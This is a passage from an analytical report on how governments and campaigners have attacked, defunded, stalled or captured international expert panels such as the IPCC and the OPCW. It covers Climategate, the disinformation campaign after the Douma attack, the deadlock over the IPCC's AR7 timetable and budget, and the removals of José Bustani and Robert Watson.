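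Even 13% may be too high, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and someone who had distrusted climate scientists for years could answer the question by repeating that distrust.

Researchers at Stanford University concluded that the emails had "no meaningful impact on public confidence in climate scientists" (Stanford Woods Institute, 2009). But the pollsters interviewed their 1,055 respondents between 17 and 29 November 2009, when many people could not yet have heard the story. Leiserowitz and colleagues cite two polls from late 2009, one run with Stanford, that asked identical questions two weeks apart. Trust in what scientists say about the environment was 11 points lower in one than in the other.

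Stanford University's *Global Warming Poll* (2010) returned to the question in June 2010, about six months after the story broke, surveying 1,000 adults with a margin of error of 4.4 points. About a third remembered hearing of "Climategate", as critics called the affair, but 71% of those could not recall any details of the emails. Only 9% of Americans said the affair showed that climate scientists should not be trusted, and 13% said the same of IPCC reports, according to *Trust in Scientists*, by Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group. These figures are close to the 13% in the other team's survey. The two teams disagree more about whether to call the effect significant than about how many people the emails affected.

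The damage did not last, at least in the country as a whole. By May 2011, trust in scientists had edged up to 76%, and 64% of Americans thought global warming was happening. The Stanford group found that 72% in 2006 and 74% in 2020 had at least moderate trust in what scientists said about the environment. Two readings fourteen years apart could miss a temporary dip, but they make a large permanent loss unlikely. In April 2026, 68% of Americans thought global warming was happening and 59% thought people were its main cause, according to *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a survey by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason universities. In 2008, those figures were 71% and 57%.

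### How quickly interest faded

*Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (Kelly 2014) describes how William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith used Google searches from 2004 to 2013 to measure how long people around the world stayed interested. Searches for "climategate" halved every six days and were at a tenth of their peak after 22 days. Far more people searched for news of the golfer Tiger Woods's extramarital affair, which broke at about the same time, but their interest faded at the same rate. Searches for "global warming hoax" jumped when the emails appeared but soon returned to their earlier level. These searches were higher in the year before the emails and the glacier error than in the year after.

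Anderegg concluded that scientists were wrong to think these events had permanently damaged public trust. The surveys support that, but the search data alone do not, because a search does not show what the person believes. Someone who types "global warming hoax" may be looking for proof of a hoax or for a rebuttal. People can also stop searching for a story because they have made up their minds about it. Goldsmith himself urged caution about inferring motives from the data (Hope, 2014, *What Google searches can (and can't) reveal about climate skepticism*).

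A later study in the same journal compared public searches with the content of sceptical blogs. DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On While Public Demands* (2014) quotes its finding that the blogs' fascination with the emails kept growing after the public lost interest. The emails gave committed opponents of climate science material to reuse for years, though most people forgot the details within months.

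### Attacks on motives, competence and data

Surveys after a real scandal cannot show which accusations caused the damage, because people hear them all at once. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) tested accusations separately in two experiments, one with 439 American college students and one with 199 American adults from an internet panel.

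Each person read 24 scientific claims, half of them fillers to disguise the purpose of the study. Of the other twelve, six appeared without an attack and six each came with a different kind of attack. One claim, for example, was that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some participants read that the study had no control group, others that the scientist was a paid consultant for the manufacturer, and others that colleagues considered him sloppy. Everyone rated each claim on a six-point scale. The researchers compared the ratings of attacked claims with the average for the same claim without an attack.

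| Attack on the scientist or study | Average fall in support, students | Average fall in support, adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a weak university | 0.07 | 0.07 |
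| Colleagues thought the scientist was sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Attacks that cited a flawed study, faked data or a conflict of interest showed no statistically reliable difference in their effects, although the researchers had expected a flaw in the study to do more damage than an attack on the scientist alone. An accusation of fraud in the study itself did no more harm than a criticism of its method. The two attacks on competence had no reliable effect.

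If the same is true of expert panels, a government can do as much damage by pointing out who pays a member as by finding a real mistake, with much less work. It is sensible for people to consider who paid for a chemical analysis, since most of them cannot check it themselves.

However, the experiment differs from a political attack in several ways. The claims were invented or obscure, so participants had no earlier opinions to defend. The conservatives and liberals who followed the email story did, and they reacted in opposite ways. Participants also read each accusation stated as fact, with no reply from the scientist and no hint that the accuser had a motive. They gave their ratings immediately, so the experiment did not measure how long the effect lasts. It also tested claims by individual scientists, whereas a panel has many members and an institution behind it. The attacks on competence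 may have failed partly because they were vaguer than the others. "Many researchers feel that he is sloppy" is a weaker charge than a finding of fraud by an ethics committee.

### The online campaign against the OPCW

Claims that rebels had staged the Douma attack appeared online as soon as news of the attack did, before anyone could have examined the evidence, according to *#TrollTracker* (2018) by DFRLab, a group that tracks disinformation. Several teams have since tried to measure how far such claims spread and who was behind them.

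Jack Nassetta and Ethan Fecht analysed more than 850,000 tweets posted after the attack. In *Russia is gearing up to misinform the U.S. public about Syria*, they wrote that new account creation rose by about 300% shortly after it. They judged that at least 44% of the new accounts existed to spread disinformation and that Russia almost certainly controlled them. *All the World Is Staged* (2018), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, attributed 16–20% of the tweets disputing the mainstream account of Syrian chemical attacks to a coordinated state campaign, almost certainly Russia's.

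If that is right, at least 80% of those tweets came from other people. Earlier work by Starbird and colleagues, cited in *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Movement* (2020), also found that activists rather than automated accounts mostly drove the related campaign against the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation. Fake accounts can still help activists reach a larger audience. In *Information Warfare in the Digital Age*, White found that after the sarin attack of April 2017, the hashtag #SyriaHoax spread partly through accounts whose purpose was to amplify it.

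The Institute for Strategic Dialogue studied 28 accounts that spread disinformation about Syria. Between January 2015 and December 2021, they posted about 47,000 tweets containing this disinformation, of which about 17,000 denied or distorted OPCW reports. Three official Russian government accounts accounted for 5% of the disinformation overall, but 13% of retweets around the time of the Douma attack. Because the study covered only these 28 accounts, it doesn't show how much of the wider conversation they made up.

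It is also hard to tell who controls an account. Researchers usually have to infer this from the account's behaviour, and a sincere activist who posts all day can look much like a paid one. After the Douma attack, the Pentagon claimed that Russian troll activity had increased by 2,000% in a day. DFRLab tested the claim and found that the evidence did not support it.

The largest figures are for reach. The network ISD identified had 1.8 million followers, according to the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights' *Russia-backed network of Syria conspiracy theorists identified*. EA WorldView reported that the analytics firm Graphika examined 12.6 million tweets and estimated that bots and trolls linked to Russian disinformation had reached 56 million people with posts about the White Helmets.

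Reach is an estimate of how many people could have seen a post. It does not show that they read it, believed it or changed their minds. Some followers are fake, and many real ones already agree with the posts. None of these studies surveyed people's views of the OPCW. To measure an effect on belief, researchers would need to ask people the same questions before and after a burst of such posts, or show the posts to some people at random and not to others.

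That gap matters because some campaigners have claimed large effects. *Deadly Disinformation*, an advocacy report that used ISD's data, says that false claims about Syria had in some cases stalled international action "when it was sorely needed". This is possible, but the volume of tweets cannot establish it. Governments had other reasons to hesitate, including the risk of a clash with Russian forces. Claims that the Douma attack was staged also did not prevent the Western airstrikes that followed.

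### How governments voted at the OPCW

Russia failed to stop the June 2018 decision that led to the Investigation and Identification Team, then tried to block the team's funding. In November 2018, the OPCW's members approved a budget that included the new team by 99 votes to 27. They approved the next budget by 106 to 19 in November 2019, days after WikiLeaks began to publish the internal emails about Douma. The increase in support suggests that the leaks did not seriously shake governments' confidence in the investigators.

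In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had punished a state this way. They cited chemical attacks in 2017, which the new team had blamed on the Syrian air force, and Syria's failure to declare all its weapons. France proposed the suspension on behalf of 46 countries. According to the Oman Observer, 87 states voted in favour, 15 voted against and 34 abstained.

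The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, and received 85%. Blocking it would have taken 44 votes against, so Russia would have needed 29 of the 34 abstaining states to join it in voting no. But fewer than half of the OPCW's 193 members voted for the suspension. A campaign to discredit the OPCW might have helped persuade some governments to abstain or stay away, though it is impossible to tell from the totals whether it did.

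Votes don't reliably show what governments believe, because governments also vote to help allies and avoid quarrels. The 15 states that opposed the suspension included Syria, Russia, China and Iran, while the sponsors included the United States and Britain. A government could accept that Syria had used poison gas and still abstain because it bought Russian weapons or disliked punishing a member. Another could vote for the suspension as a favour to France without having read the investigators' report.

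Elections to the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council are even harder to interpret. Russia had sat on the council since the organisation began work in 1997, but it lost its bid for another term in November 2023, when Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine won the seats it had competed for. It tried again in 2024 and failed. These defeats left it without a vote in the body that oversees the OPCW's work between annual meetings. But they came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so they probably reflect governments' views of the war more than their views of the evidence from Syria.

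On 9 July 2026 the council restored Syria's rights. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition* reports that Qatar proposed the decision, 66 other states co-sponsored it and the council adopted it by consensus. The members cited "a significant change in circumstances" since the fall of the Assad government, but did not withdraw any finding against it. Politics probably helped too. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* noted that President Trump had said the day before that the United States would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

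Meanwhile, new evidence had supported one of the reasons for the suspension. In May 2026, the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets that the Assad government had never declared, Newsday reported.

Russia's earlier attacks on the OPCW did not stop Syria from reversing its position once its government changed. In 2021 the Syrian government denied having used chemical weapons and voted against the suspension. After Assad fell, the country's new envoy to the OPCW said the old government had used them for 12 years, most recently in December 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW*. The new leaders had access to Syrian records that outsiders lacked, but they had also fought Assad and had no reason to defend him.

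### Whether courts and agencies kept using the findings

A regulator or court that relies on a panel must give reasons for its decisions, so it is easier to tell whether an attack has influenced them. The best example is the US Environmental Protection Agency's "endangerment finding" of December 2009, issued weeks after the emails appeared. The agency formally found that greenhouse gases endangered public health and welfare, which gave it a legal basis for limiting emissions from cars. The finding drew heavily on the IPCC's reports.

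Opponents asked the agency to reconsider because of the emails and the errors in the IPCC's 2007 report. The agency examined the material and refused in 2010. It found no support for the claim that scientists had conspired to manipulate data, and concluded that the emails did not undermine the IPCC's finding that people were warming the planet.

Several states and industry groups then sued, arguing among other things that the agency had handed its judgement to the IPCC and other scientific bodies. In 2012 a federal appeals court unanimously rejected this argument and upheld the endangerment finding. The court held that the agency could rely on published assessments without repeating the research, and that the errors the challengers had found did not justify reopening the decision.

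The agency and the court had to examine specific errors and decide whether they affected the conclusion, which few members of the public had the time or knowledge to do. That may be why the scandal had less effect on the agency and the court than on the conservatives in the surveys. But a single American case is weak evidence of how courts and agencies elsewhere respond to attacks on a panel.

The ruling also did not guarantee that the government would keep acting on the science. In February 2026, under President Trump, the agency repealed the endangerment finding. It argued mainly that Congress had never given it the power to regulate car emissions to address climate change. This argument did not require the agency to prove the IPCC wrong.

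## How can governments starve or stall a panel without a veto?

A government without a veto can still hold up a panel by withholding money, refusing to approve its budget or persuading other states to vote against it. Since January 2024 the IPCC's members have failed at six meetings in a row to agree when its next three main reports should appear, because the panel works by consensus and a few countries object to the dates that many others want. The dispute spread to the budget, and in December 2026 governments approved only part of the spending planned for 2027. The United States, historically the largest contributor, has stopped paying and ordered its officials to withdraw. In UN bodies that can vote, opponents ended an investigation into the war in Yemen but failed several times to cut off money for other investigations.

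### Permission to spend, and money to spend

The UN General Assembly sets each country's assessed contribution, its compulsory share of the UN's regular budget, mainly according to national income. The United States has the largest share, 22%. A state can lose its vote in the Assembly once its debts reach two full years of contributions, so a government can withhold a great deal before it faces any penalty.

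A government that stops its voluntary contributions faces no penalty. The IPCC depends on a Trust Fund that member governments support entirely through such contributions, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok*.

The IPCC has a small budget for an international organisation because the scientists who write its reports work for free. It needs money for its secretariat, its meetings and the travel of scientists from poorer countries. Its approved budget for 2027 is about 9.4 million Swiss francs, according to El Folio's *El IPCC aprueba fondos para 2027 y deja su informe sin fecha* (2026).

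A panel can run into trouble if donors stop paying or if members cannot agree on what it may spend. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained that without an agreed budget the IPCC's secretariat "is not allowed to use the money it has". Once members approve a budget, donors still have to fund it.

The IPCC faced both a funding shortage and delays in 2026. In March, Inger Andersen, the head of the UN Environment Programme, told its members that spending had exceeded contributions for several years. The Trust Fund would soon run out if that continued, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026).

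### How a consensus rule slows everything down

The IPCC's members try to decide everything by consensus, including the work plan, the budget and the agenda of each meeting. A country can therefore stall a decision without winning any support, by objecting until the meeting runs out of time.

If the IPCC cannot reach consensus on a procedural question, its principles allow it to fall back on the rules of the World Meteorological Organization, which permit votes. Governments have not used a vote to settle the timetable. A vote would probably produce a decision quickly, but it might give the losing governments a reason to disown the reports.

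The March 2026 meeting in Bangkok showed how much time the rule can take up. The IPCC's chair, the British scientist Jim Skea, had left the timetable off the draft agenda because he saw no sign that governments would compromise. Saudi Arabia, India, China, Russia, Kenya and four other countries wanted it discussed. Delegates adopted an agenda only on the afternoon of the first day, after agreeing to add the item. Saudi Arabia warned that putting off the timetable until October risked leaving the budget unapproved. The budget did go unapproved, though Saudi Arabia could itself block approval.

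Consensus also makes it harder to see who is objecting. Germany and France complained in Bangkok that the official reports of earlier sessions did not show which country had said what. Saudi Arabia opposed even counting how many speakers had taken each side, and India argued that the numbers did not matter in a body that works by consensus. Members could not agree on the reports of three earlier sessions and postponed them. Outsiders know the countries' positions mainly because Earth Negotiations Bulletin has reporters in the room.

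### Six meetings without a timetable

The disputed dates matter because of the global stocktake, a review of the world's progress on climate change that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. Governments are supposed to use its results when they set their next emissions targets. The first stocktake, which ended in 2023, drew on the IPCC's sixth assessment. The second will end at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028.

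In Istanbul in January 2024, governments agreed that the IPCC would publish the final synthesis of its seventh assessment in 2029, but they did not agree when to publish the three working group reports that the synthesis will summarise. They still had not agreed after meetings in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa.

In earlier IPCC cycles, governments routinely followed the scientists' advice on dates, according to Øvrebø's *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp* (2026). This time, the scientists leading the work advised publishing all three reports in 2028. The Hangzhou session finished more than 30 hours late (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025*, 2025). In Lima, a compromise with longer timelines won over neither side (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 27–30 October 2025*, 2025). Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented'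 in IPCC history* (2025) later reported that once-routine matters now took up hours of bitter argument.

By the end of the Addis Ababa meeting in October 2026, delegates had narrowed seven proposals down to four. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists them:

| Option | Physical climate | Effects and adaptation | Limiting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
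| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The options set nearly the same date for the first report. For the other two, which bear most directly on whether countries are doing enough, the dates in options 1 and 3 are nine and ten months apart, and the summit falls between them.

### The case for later reports

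India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have argued most prominently for more time. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) also lists China among the countries that resisted a 2028 deadline.

Their main argument is about workload. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, leaving them little more than three years to finish all three reports before the summit. Governments must review thousands of pages and then approve each summary line by line. Under a fast schedule, governments would do this three times in a few months while also preparing for the climate negotiations. A poor country may have only a few officials to cover all the meetings, while a rich one can send a different team to each.

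India said its concern was whether scientists from developing countries could take part properly and see their research represented, rather than anything "mechanical or logistical". Kenya also put inclusion first. Saudi Arabia said a small group's political priorities should not determine the schedule. Russia called option 3 ideal and saw little risk that a longer schedule would drive authors away or leave the reports out of date.

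India also made the good point that only the first report would be ready under option 1 by the end of the stocktake's technical phase in June 2028. Experts go through the evidence in that phase. The other reports would reach ministers before the summit but too late for much of the expert discussion. Governments had also never agreed to match the IPCC's schedule to the stocktake. A group set up to study the question during the previous assessment ended in deadlock.

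The IPCC's recent meetings support the complaint about unequal participation. Varadhan (2026) reports in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* that the Addis Ababa session overran and that many delegations from the poorest countries and small islands had to leave. Before the online talks in December, more than 30 African countries warned the secretariat about unreliable electricity and internet connections. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, said that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part.

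### The charge of obstruction

Many of the countries with the fewest officials nevertheless want the reports sooner. Two negotiating groups, the Least Developed Countries and the Alliance of Small Island States, pushed for all three reports in 2028, as did many rich countries. Antigua and Barbuda proposed finishing them by April 2028. These governments would also struggle with a crowded schedule but apparently think it worth the trouble. After the Addis Ababa meeting, a climate envoy from a Pacific island state called it a "travesty" that "a handful of countries" kept delaying the reports.

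Daniela Schmidt, a former IPCC lead author, made the accusation more directly in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reports some countries have delayed approving the IPCC budget*. She said delay would only buy time for those who did not want change, and suggested that the panel start publicly naming those who were blocking agreement. Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, quotes an expert who feared opponents would use a missed stocktake to weaken the Paris Agreement.

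Saudi Arabia and Russia export a lot of oil and gas and would benefit from weaker climate policies. That gives others a reason to suspect their motives, but it cannot explain why Kenya agrees with them. India's complaint that richer countries dominate climate research is also much older than this dispute.

The position on the budget is harder to defend. The Trust Fund pays for scientists and officials from developing countries to attend IPCC meetings. A government worried about their participation would have good reason to approve this money even while it argued about dates. Instead, Saudi Arabia, India and Russia were among the countries that questioned whether the panel could commit certain spending before it had a timetable. They had a point, since the exact number of meetings needed in 2027 depends on the dates, and some budget proposals seemed to assume an earlier schedule. But governments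 could have approved the travel money and held back only the spending that depended on the dates.

Countries that want later reports can get them without winning the argument, because each meeting that ends without a decision makes the 2028 dates less realistic. Countries that want to keep those dates need everyone's agreement soon. The first group therefore has little reason to compromise, whatever its motives, and a sincere concern about workload would look much the same from outside as a deliberate attempt to delay.

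These governments object to the IPCC's procedure, and none has based its case on an error in the science. A later schedule would satisfy them, whereas other critics reject every answer. A fairer test of their sincerity would be to offer a remedy for their stated concern that doesn't delay the reports until after the summit, such as paying for larger delegations from poor countries and leaving more time between approval sessions.

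### From Addis Ababa to a partial budget

Skea said in April that the IPCC could publish the reports by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a timetable before the end of 2026. Governments were therefore supposed to settle the timetable at the Addis Ababa session from 12 to 16 October. Skea formed a negotiating group on the second day, but it kept to its allotted hours until the day before the meeting was due to end. He suspended the session on the Friday evening. Governments had agreed on neither a timetable nor a budget, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting, and Skea called the session a "profound disappointment".

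Much of the IPCC's activity would have stopped at the end of December without a budget for 2027. Scientists working on the reports published an open letter about the lack of funds and the uncertain dates, according to Berwyn's *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (2026).

Governments resumed the talks online on 1 December and reached a deal early on 4 December. They approved a revised budget of about 11.3 million Swiss francs for 2026 and 9.4 million for 2027, a fall of about 17% as the assessment enters its busiest period. The budget keeps the secretariat running and pays for some of the work on the reports, but not for several authors' meetings or the preparations for the synthesis, which will need a further decision. Governments again put off deciding the timetable, this time until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027.

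The IPCC said in a press release that it could continue work on all its planned reports, and quoted Skea praising the "constructive tone" of the talks. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on the physical climate, called the press release "misleading" because the work would continue only "under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea himself described the deal as a "severe compromise" to avoid a financial "precipice" in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks.

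El Folio points out that governments have not formally chosen to delay the reports, and that some of the options still under consideration would deliver all three in 2028. But the Singapore meeting falls after the deadline Skea set, so the countries that wanted later reports may get them even if governments never agree to a delay.

### What the American withdrawal stopped

The United States instead stopped taking part in the IPCC. In early 2025 the Trump administration reportedly refused to let officials attend the panel's session in Hangzhou, the first the country had missed since the panel began in 1988. The country also missed the next session, nominated no authors for the seventh assessment and paid nothing in 2025.

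On 7 January 2026 President Trump formally ordered American agencies to leave the IPCC and 65 other bodies, including the UN climate treaty and the International Cotton Advisory Committee. The White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) requires them to leave as soon as possible because membership is "contrary to the interests of the United States". The order does not mention any of the IPCC's findings.

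The IPCC has no formal procedure for leaving. Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part, so a country withdraws by staying away and can come back by sending a delegation.

The most obvious loss is money. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal calculates that the United States has provided about $67 million over the IPCC's history, around 30% of all voluntary contributions and more than four times what the next-largest direct contributor, the European Union, has given. That averages less than $2 million a year, which many governments could afford to replace, though none is required to.

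NASA, the American space agency, ended its contract for the office that supported the IPCC's working group on limiting emissions. It also abolished its post of chief scientist, held by Kate Calvin, one of the working group's two leaders.

American scientists kept working on the reports. Universities and other organisations could still nominate them, and 55 authors work at American institutions. Governments usually pay for their scientists' travel, so a new group of universities, the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, began raising money for it. Chris Field, an American scientist who once led an IPCC working group, said several charitable foundations had also helped.

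Nobody seems to have made up the shortfall in the IPCC Trust Fund. When the first Trump administration cut its contribution in 2017, other countries gave more, and the United States later resumed paying. But in October 2025, the IPCC warned of an "accelerating decline" in contributions and asked its members to increase them. The warning covered more than American contributions, so the US withdrawal explains only part of the shortage.

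By leaving, the United States also lost its influence over the panel. American officials who do not attend cannot object to a timetable, a budget or a sentence in a summary, as Saudi Arabia still can because it stayed. If the administration wanted to weaken the IPCC's conclusions, it could probably have done more by keeping its seat and refusing to agree to them. Scientists have lost a major donor, but they also face one fewer likely objector.

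### How the Human Rights Council ended the Yemen investigation

No single government can end a panel that depends on a majority vote, but the panel's opponents can try to win the majority. This happened to the Group of Eminent Experts on Yemen, which the UN Human Rights Council created in 2017 to investigate abuses in the country's civil war. Its three experts reported that all sides might have committed war crimes, including the military coalition led by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In 2020 they urged the Security Council to refer the war to the International Criminal Court.

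The experts' mandate needed regular renewal. In 2020 the Human Rights Council extended it by 22 votes to 12, with 12 abstentions. On 7 October 2021 it rejected another extension by 21 votes to 18, with 7 abstentions. Members had never before voted down a resolution in the Council's fifteen years. Bahrain, a member of the coalition, had called for the vote and accused the experts of spreading misinformation.

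Saudi Arabia had no seat on the Council at the time, so it needed other countries to vote against the renewal. In December 2021 the *Guardian*, relying on unnamed sources, reported that Saudi Arabia had used threats and rewards. Saudi officials allegedly warned Indonesia that its citizens might have trouble travelling to Mecca if it did not vote no. Togo, which also voted no, announced around the same time that it would open an embassy in Riyadh and receive Saudi money to fight terrorism. Both countries had abstained the year before.

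If Indonesia and Togo had abstained again, the renewal would still have lost by 19 votes to 18. Some of the shift also came from new members, since the Council's membership changes each year. But the margin was so small that a country with money and religious influence needed to persuade only a few governments.

The investigation closed. Unlike the North Korea sanctions monitors, it had no group of governments ready to continue its work, although a separate Security Council panel kept reporting on breaches of the Yemen sanctions.

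### Second attempts in the UN budget committee

The Human Rights Council can create an investigation, but the money has to come from the UN's regular budget, which the General Assembly negotiates each year in its Fifth Committee. All 193 UN members sit on the committee, so a government that has lost the argument over a mandate can contest it again when its costs come up for approval.

In 2019, Russia tried to cut off funding for the mechanism that gathers evidence of serious crimes in Syria. The General Assembly had created the mechanism in 2016, and voluntary contributions funded it at first. When the Assembly moved to include it in the regular budget for 2020, Russia argued that it was illegitimate and proposed amendments to remove the money. Russia lost every vote. The Assembly adopted a $3.07 billion budget that included the mechanism, which legally obliged Russia to help pay for it.

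In December 2021, Israel tried to stop the UN General Assembly from funding a permanent inquiry into violations in Israel and the Palestinian territories. The Assembly approved about $4 million for the inquiry for 2022 by 125 votes to 8, with 34 abstentions. In March 2022, Ethiopia asked the Assembly's budget committee, the Fifth Committee, to withhold all money from an inquiry into the war in its Tigray region. The committee refused by 66 votes to 27, with 39 abstentions.

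These attempts failed because the committee could vote. It prefers to work by consensus, which gives objectors some power to bargain over staff and travel, but they know the majority can overrule them. The IPCC's members do not usually overrule objectors by vote.

The Ethiopia inquiry won the budget vote, but its mandate ran out in October 2023 after no government proposed to renew it.

### Targeted cuts and the UN's shortage of cash

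Investigators can also lose money when no one has targeted them. The UN is short of cash because many governments pay their assessed contributions late or in part. In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned that unpaid contributions had reached a record $1.57 billion and that the organisation could run out of money by July. An old rule worsened the shortage by requiring the UN to credit unspent funds to its members, even when some of that money had never arrived. The Assembly had already cut the regular budget for 2026 to $3.45 billion, about 7% less than in 2025.

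A funding shortage can delay an investigation as effectively as a hostile vote. In February 2025 the Human Rights Council ordered a commission of inquiry into abuses in eastern Congo, but the UN struggled to find the money to start it. Many other UN offices were also leaving posts empty, and UN members had not voted to withhold funding from this inquiry in particular.

The best way to tell a targeted cut from a general cash shortage is to compare the panel with similar bodies. Israel, Russia and Ethiopia each asked for cuts to one investigation that concerned them or an ally, but not to comparable inquiries. A general shortage affects inquiries regardless of whom they investigate. A government can still use the shortage as cover, for instance by proposing savings that fall on an investigation it dislikes, so the comparison has to include what else it offered to cut.

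The American withdrawal from the IPCC falls somewhere between general cost-cutting and a targeted attack on climate work. The IPCC was one of 66 bodies on the withdrawal list, and the United States also owes large sums to the UN as a whole. But 18 of the 66 deal with climate change, biodiversity or clean energy, far more than one would expect if the only aim had been to save money.

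## How have panels been captured, or made to look captured?

In the 1990s American intelligence agencies used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. In April 2002 the United States led a campaign that removed the head of the OPCW, and it also helped replace the chair of the IPCC. In 2020 China negotiated terms that gave it control of most of the evidence for a World Health Organization (WHO) study of the origins of COVID-19. There is little proof that a government dictated a panel's findings in these cases, though China came close. But each episode gave later critics a true example of powerful states interfering with a panel.

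Capture is hard to prove because much of it looks like normal business. Governments are supposed to elect a panel's leaders, nominate its experts, supply it with information and negotiate its terms of work. Proving capture requires evidence that a government used these powers to steer the panel.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997. Member states renewed his term by acclamation in May 2000, a year early and with American support. In January 2002 the United States began trying to remove him.

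*Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that American diplomats first worked quietly through Brazil to remove Bustani, with help from Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea. When that failed, they put a no-confidence motion to the OPCW's Executive Council in March. The motion needed the votes of two-thirds of all 41 members, but only 17 voted for it, with five against and 18 abstaining. The United States then called a special session of all the member states, where abstentions did not count. On 22 April they dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The 48 votes were 87% of those cast, but came from only a third of the OPCW's 145 members.

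Money probably affected the result. The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget and, according to an official there, had hinted that it would withhold the rest of that year's dues if Bustani stayed. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), Bustani put the unpaid amount at six million euros and asked, "Is the OPCW's independence this cheap?"

The US representative accused Bustani of mismanaging the OPCW by overspending, ignoring the Executive Council and making arbitrary staff decisions (Mahley 2002, *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*). The OPCW expected to carry out only 55% of its planned inspections that year. Bustani blamed member states for underfunding it. He said that the external auditor had found nothing wrong and that his critics had turned down his offer of an independent inquiry.

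On 5 April Bustani told foreign ministers that he would give big donors no special treatment. According to Mahley, the United States received a private note from Bustani the same day, offering to make an American, "freely chosen by the United States", his deputy if it dropped the special session. If Mahley quoted the note fairly, Bustani was willing to trade away some of the independence he was defending in public.

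Bustani said he was ousted because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have obliged it to declare any chemical weapons and admit OPCW inspectors. Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in the 1990s, so the inspectors would probably have found none. The United States was then building a case for war on the claim that Iraq still had them. Bustani said in the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq* that his plans for a visit "caused an uproar in Washington".

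John Bolton, the undersecretary of state who ran the campaign, told the same reporter that Bustani had made this argument only after the invasion. Bolton's claim is at best half right. Bustani may not have spoken publicly about a war in 2002, but he told the special session, eleven months before the invasion, that he was under attack for seeking Iraq's membership. In March 2002, a US paper had already complained about his involvement in Iraq.

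The most useful witnesses are two officials from Bolton's own bureau, whom the Associated Press interviewed in 2005. Avis Bohlen, a former deputy to Bolton, said that others had first proposed removing Bustani, but that the Iraq initiative "made Bolton decide he had to go". Ralph Earle, an arms negotiator, said he and his colleagues had grown unhappy with Bustani's management and ego. Both thought that recruiting new members was part of Bustani's job but that he should have consulted Washington. In 2002, however, an unnamed American official had said the last straw was Bustani's attempt to remove his Australian deputy. Most likely, the complaints about management were at least partly sincere, and the Iraq initiative turned them into a campaign to remove Bustani.

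Bustani took his case to the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international organisations. The OPCW argued that his dismissal was a political decision, which the tribunal had no power to review. In *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, the judges rejected that argument, called the reasons for the dismissal "extremely vague" and ruled it unlawful. They reasoned that if members could dismiss a director-general whenever they liked, every official would be open to political pressure. Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body.

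The tribunal awarded Bustani his lost pay and 50,000 euros in damages. He had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW had already replaced him with Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina. The judges found the dismissal unlawful on other grounds, so they did not rule on Bustani's claim that the OPCW had misused its authority by giving in to American threats over money. The judgment therefore does not establish why the United States wanted him removed.

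It is also doubtful that this was full capture, because although the United States got rid of a director-general, none of this evidence shows that it controlled the OPCW's inspections or findings afterwards. The lasting harm was that the post became less secure. Heinrich Reimann, the Swiss diplomat who had chaired the session, later called the removal an "unfortunate precedent".

### The replacement of Robert Watson

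Three days before the vote on Bustani, governments replaced Robert Watson as chair of the IPCC. Watson, an atmospheric scientist who also worked for the World Bank, wanted another term but lost to Rajendra Pachauri by 76 votes to 49. Pachauri, an Indian energy economist, was still chair during the glacier affair. Unlike Bustani, Watson had reached the end of his term, so governments were free to choose someone else.

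The suspicion of capture comes from a memo that a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil faxed to the White House on 6 February 2001, less than three weeks after George W. Bush became president. The memo asked whether the United States could have Watson replaced. According to Climate Files, an archive of documents about the politics of climate change, the memo also recommended Richard Lindzen and John Christy, two scientists well known for doubting the seriousness of global warming, for posts managing American participation in the IPCC.

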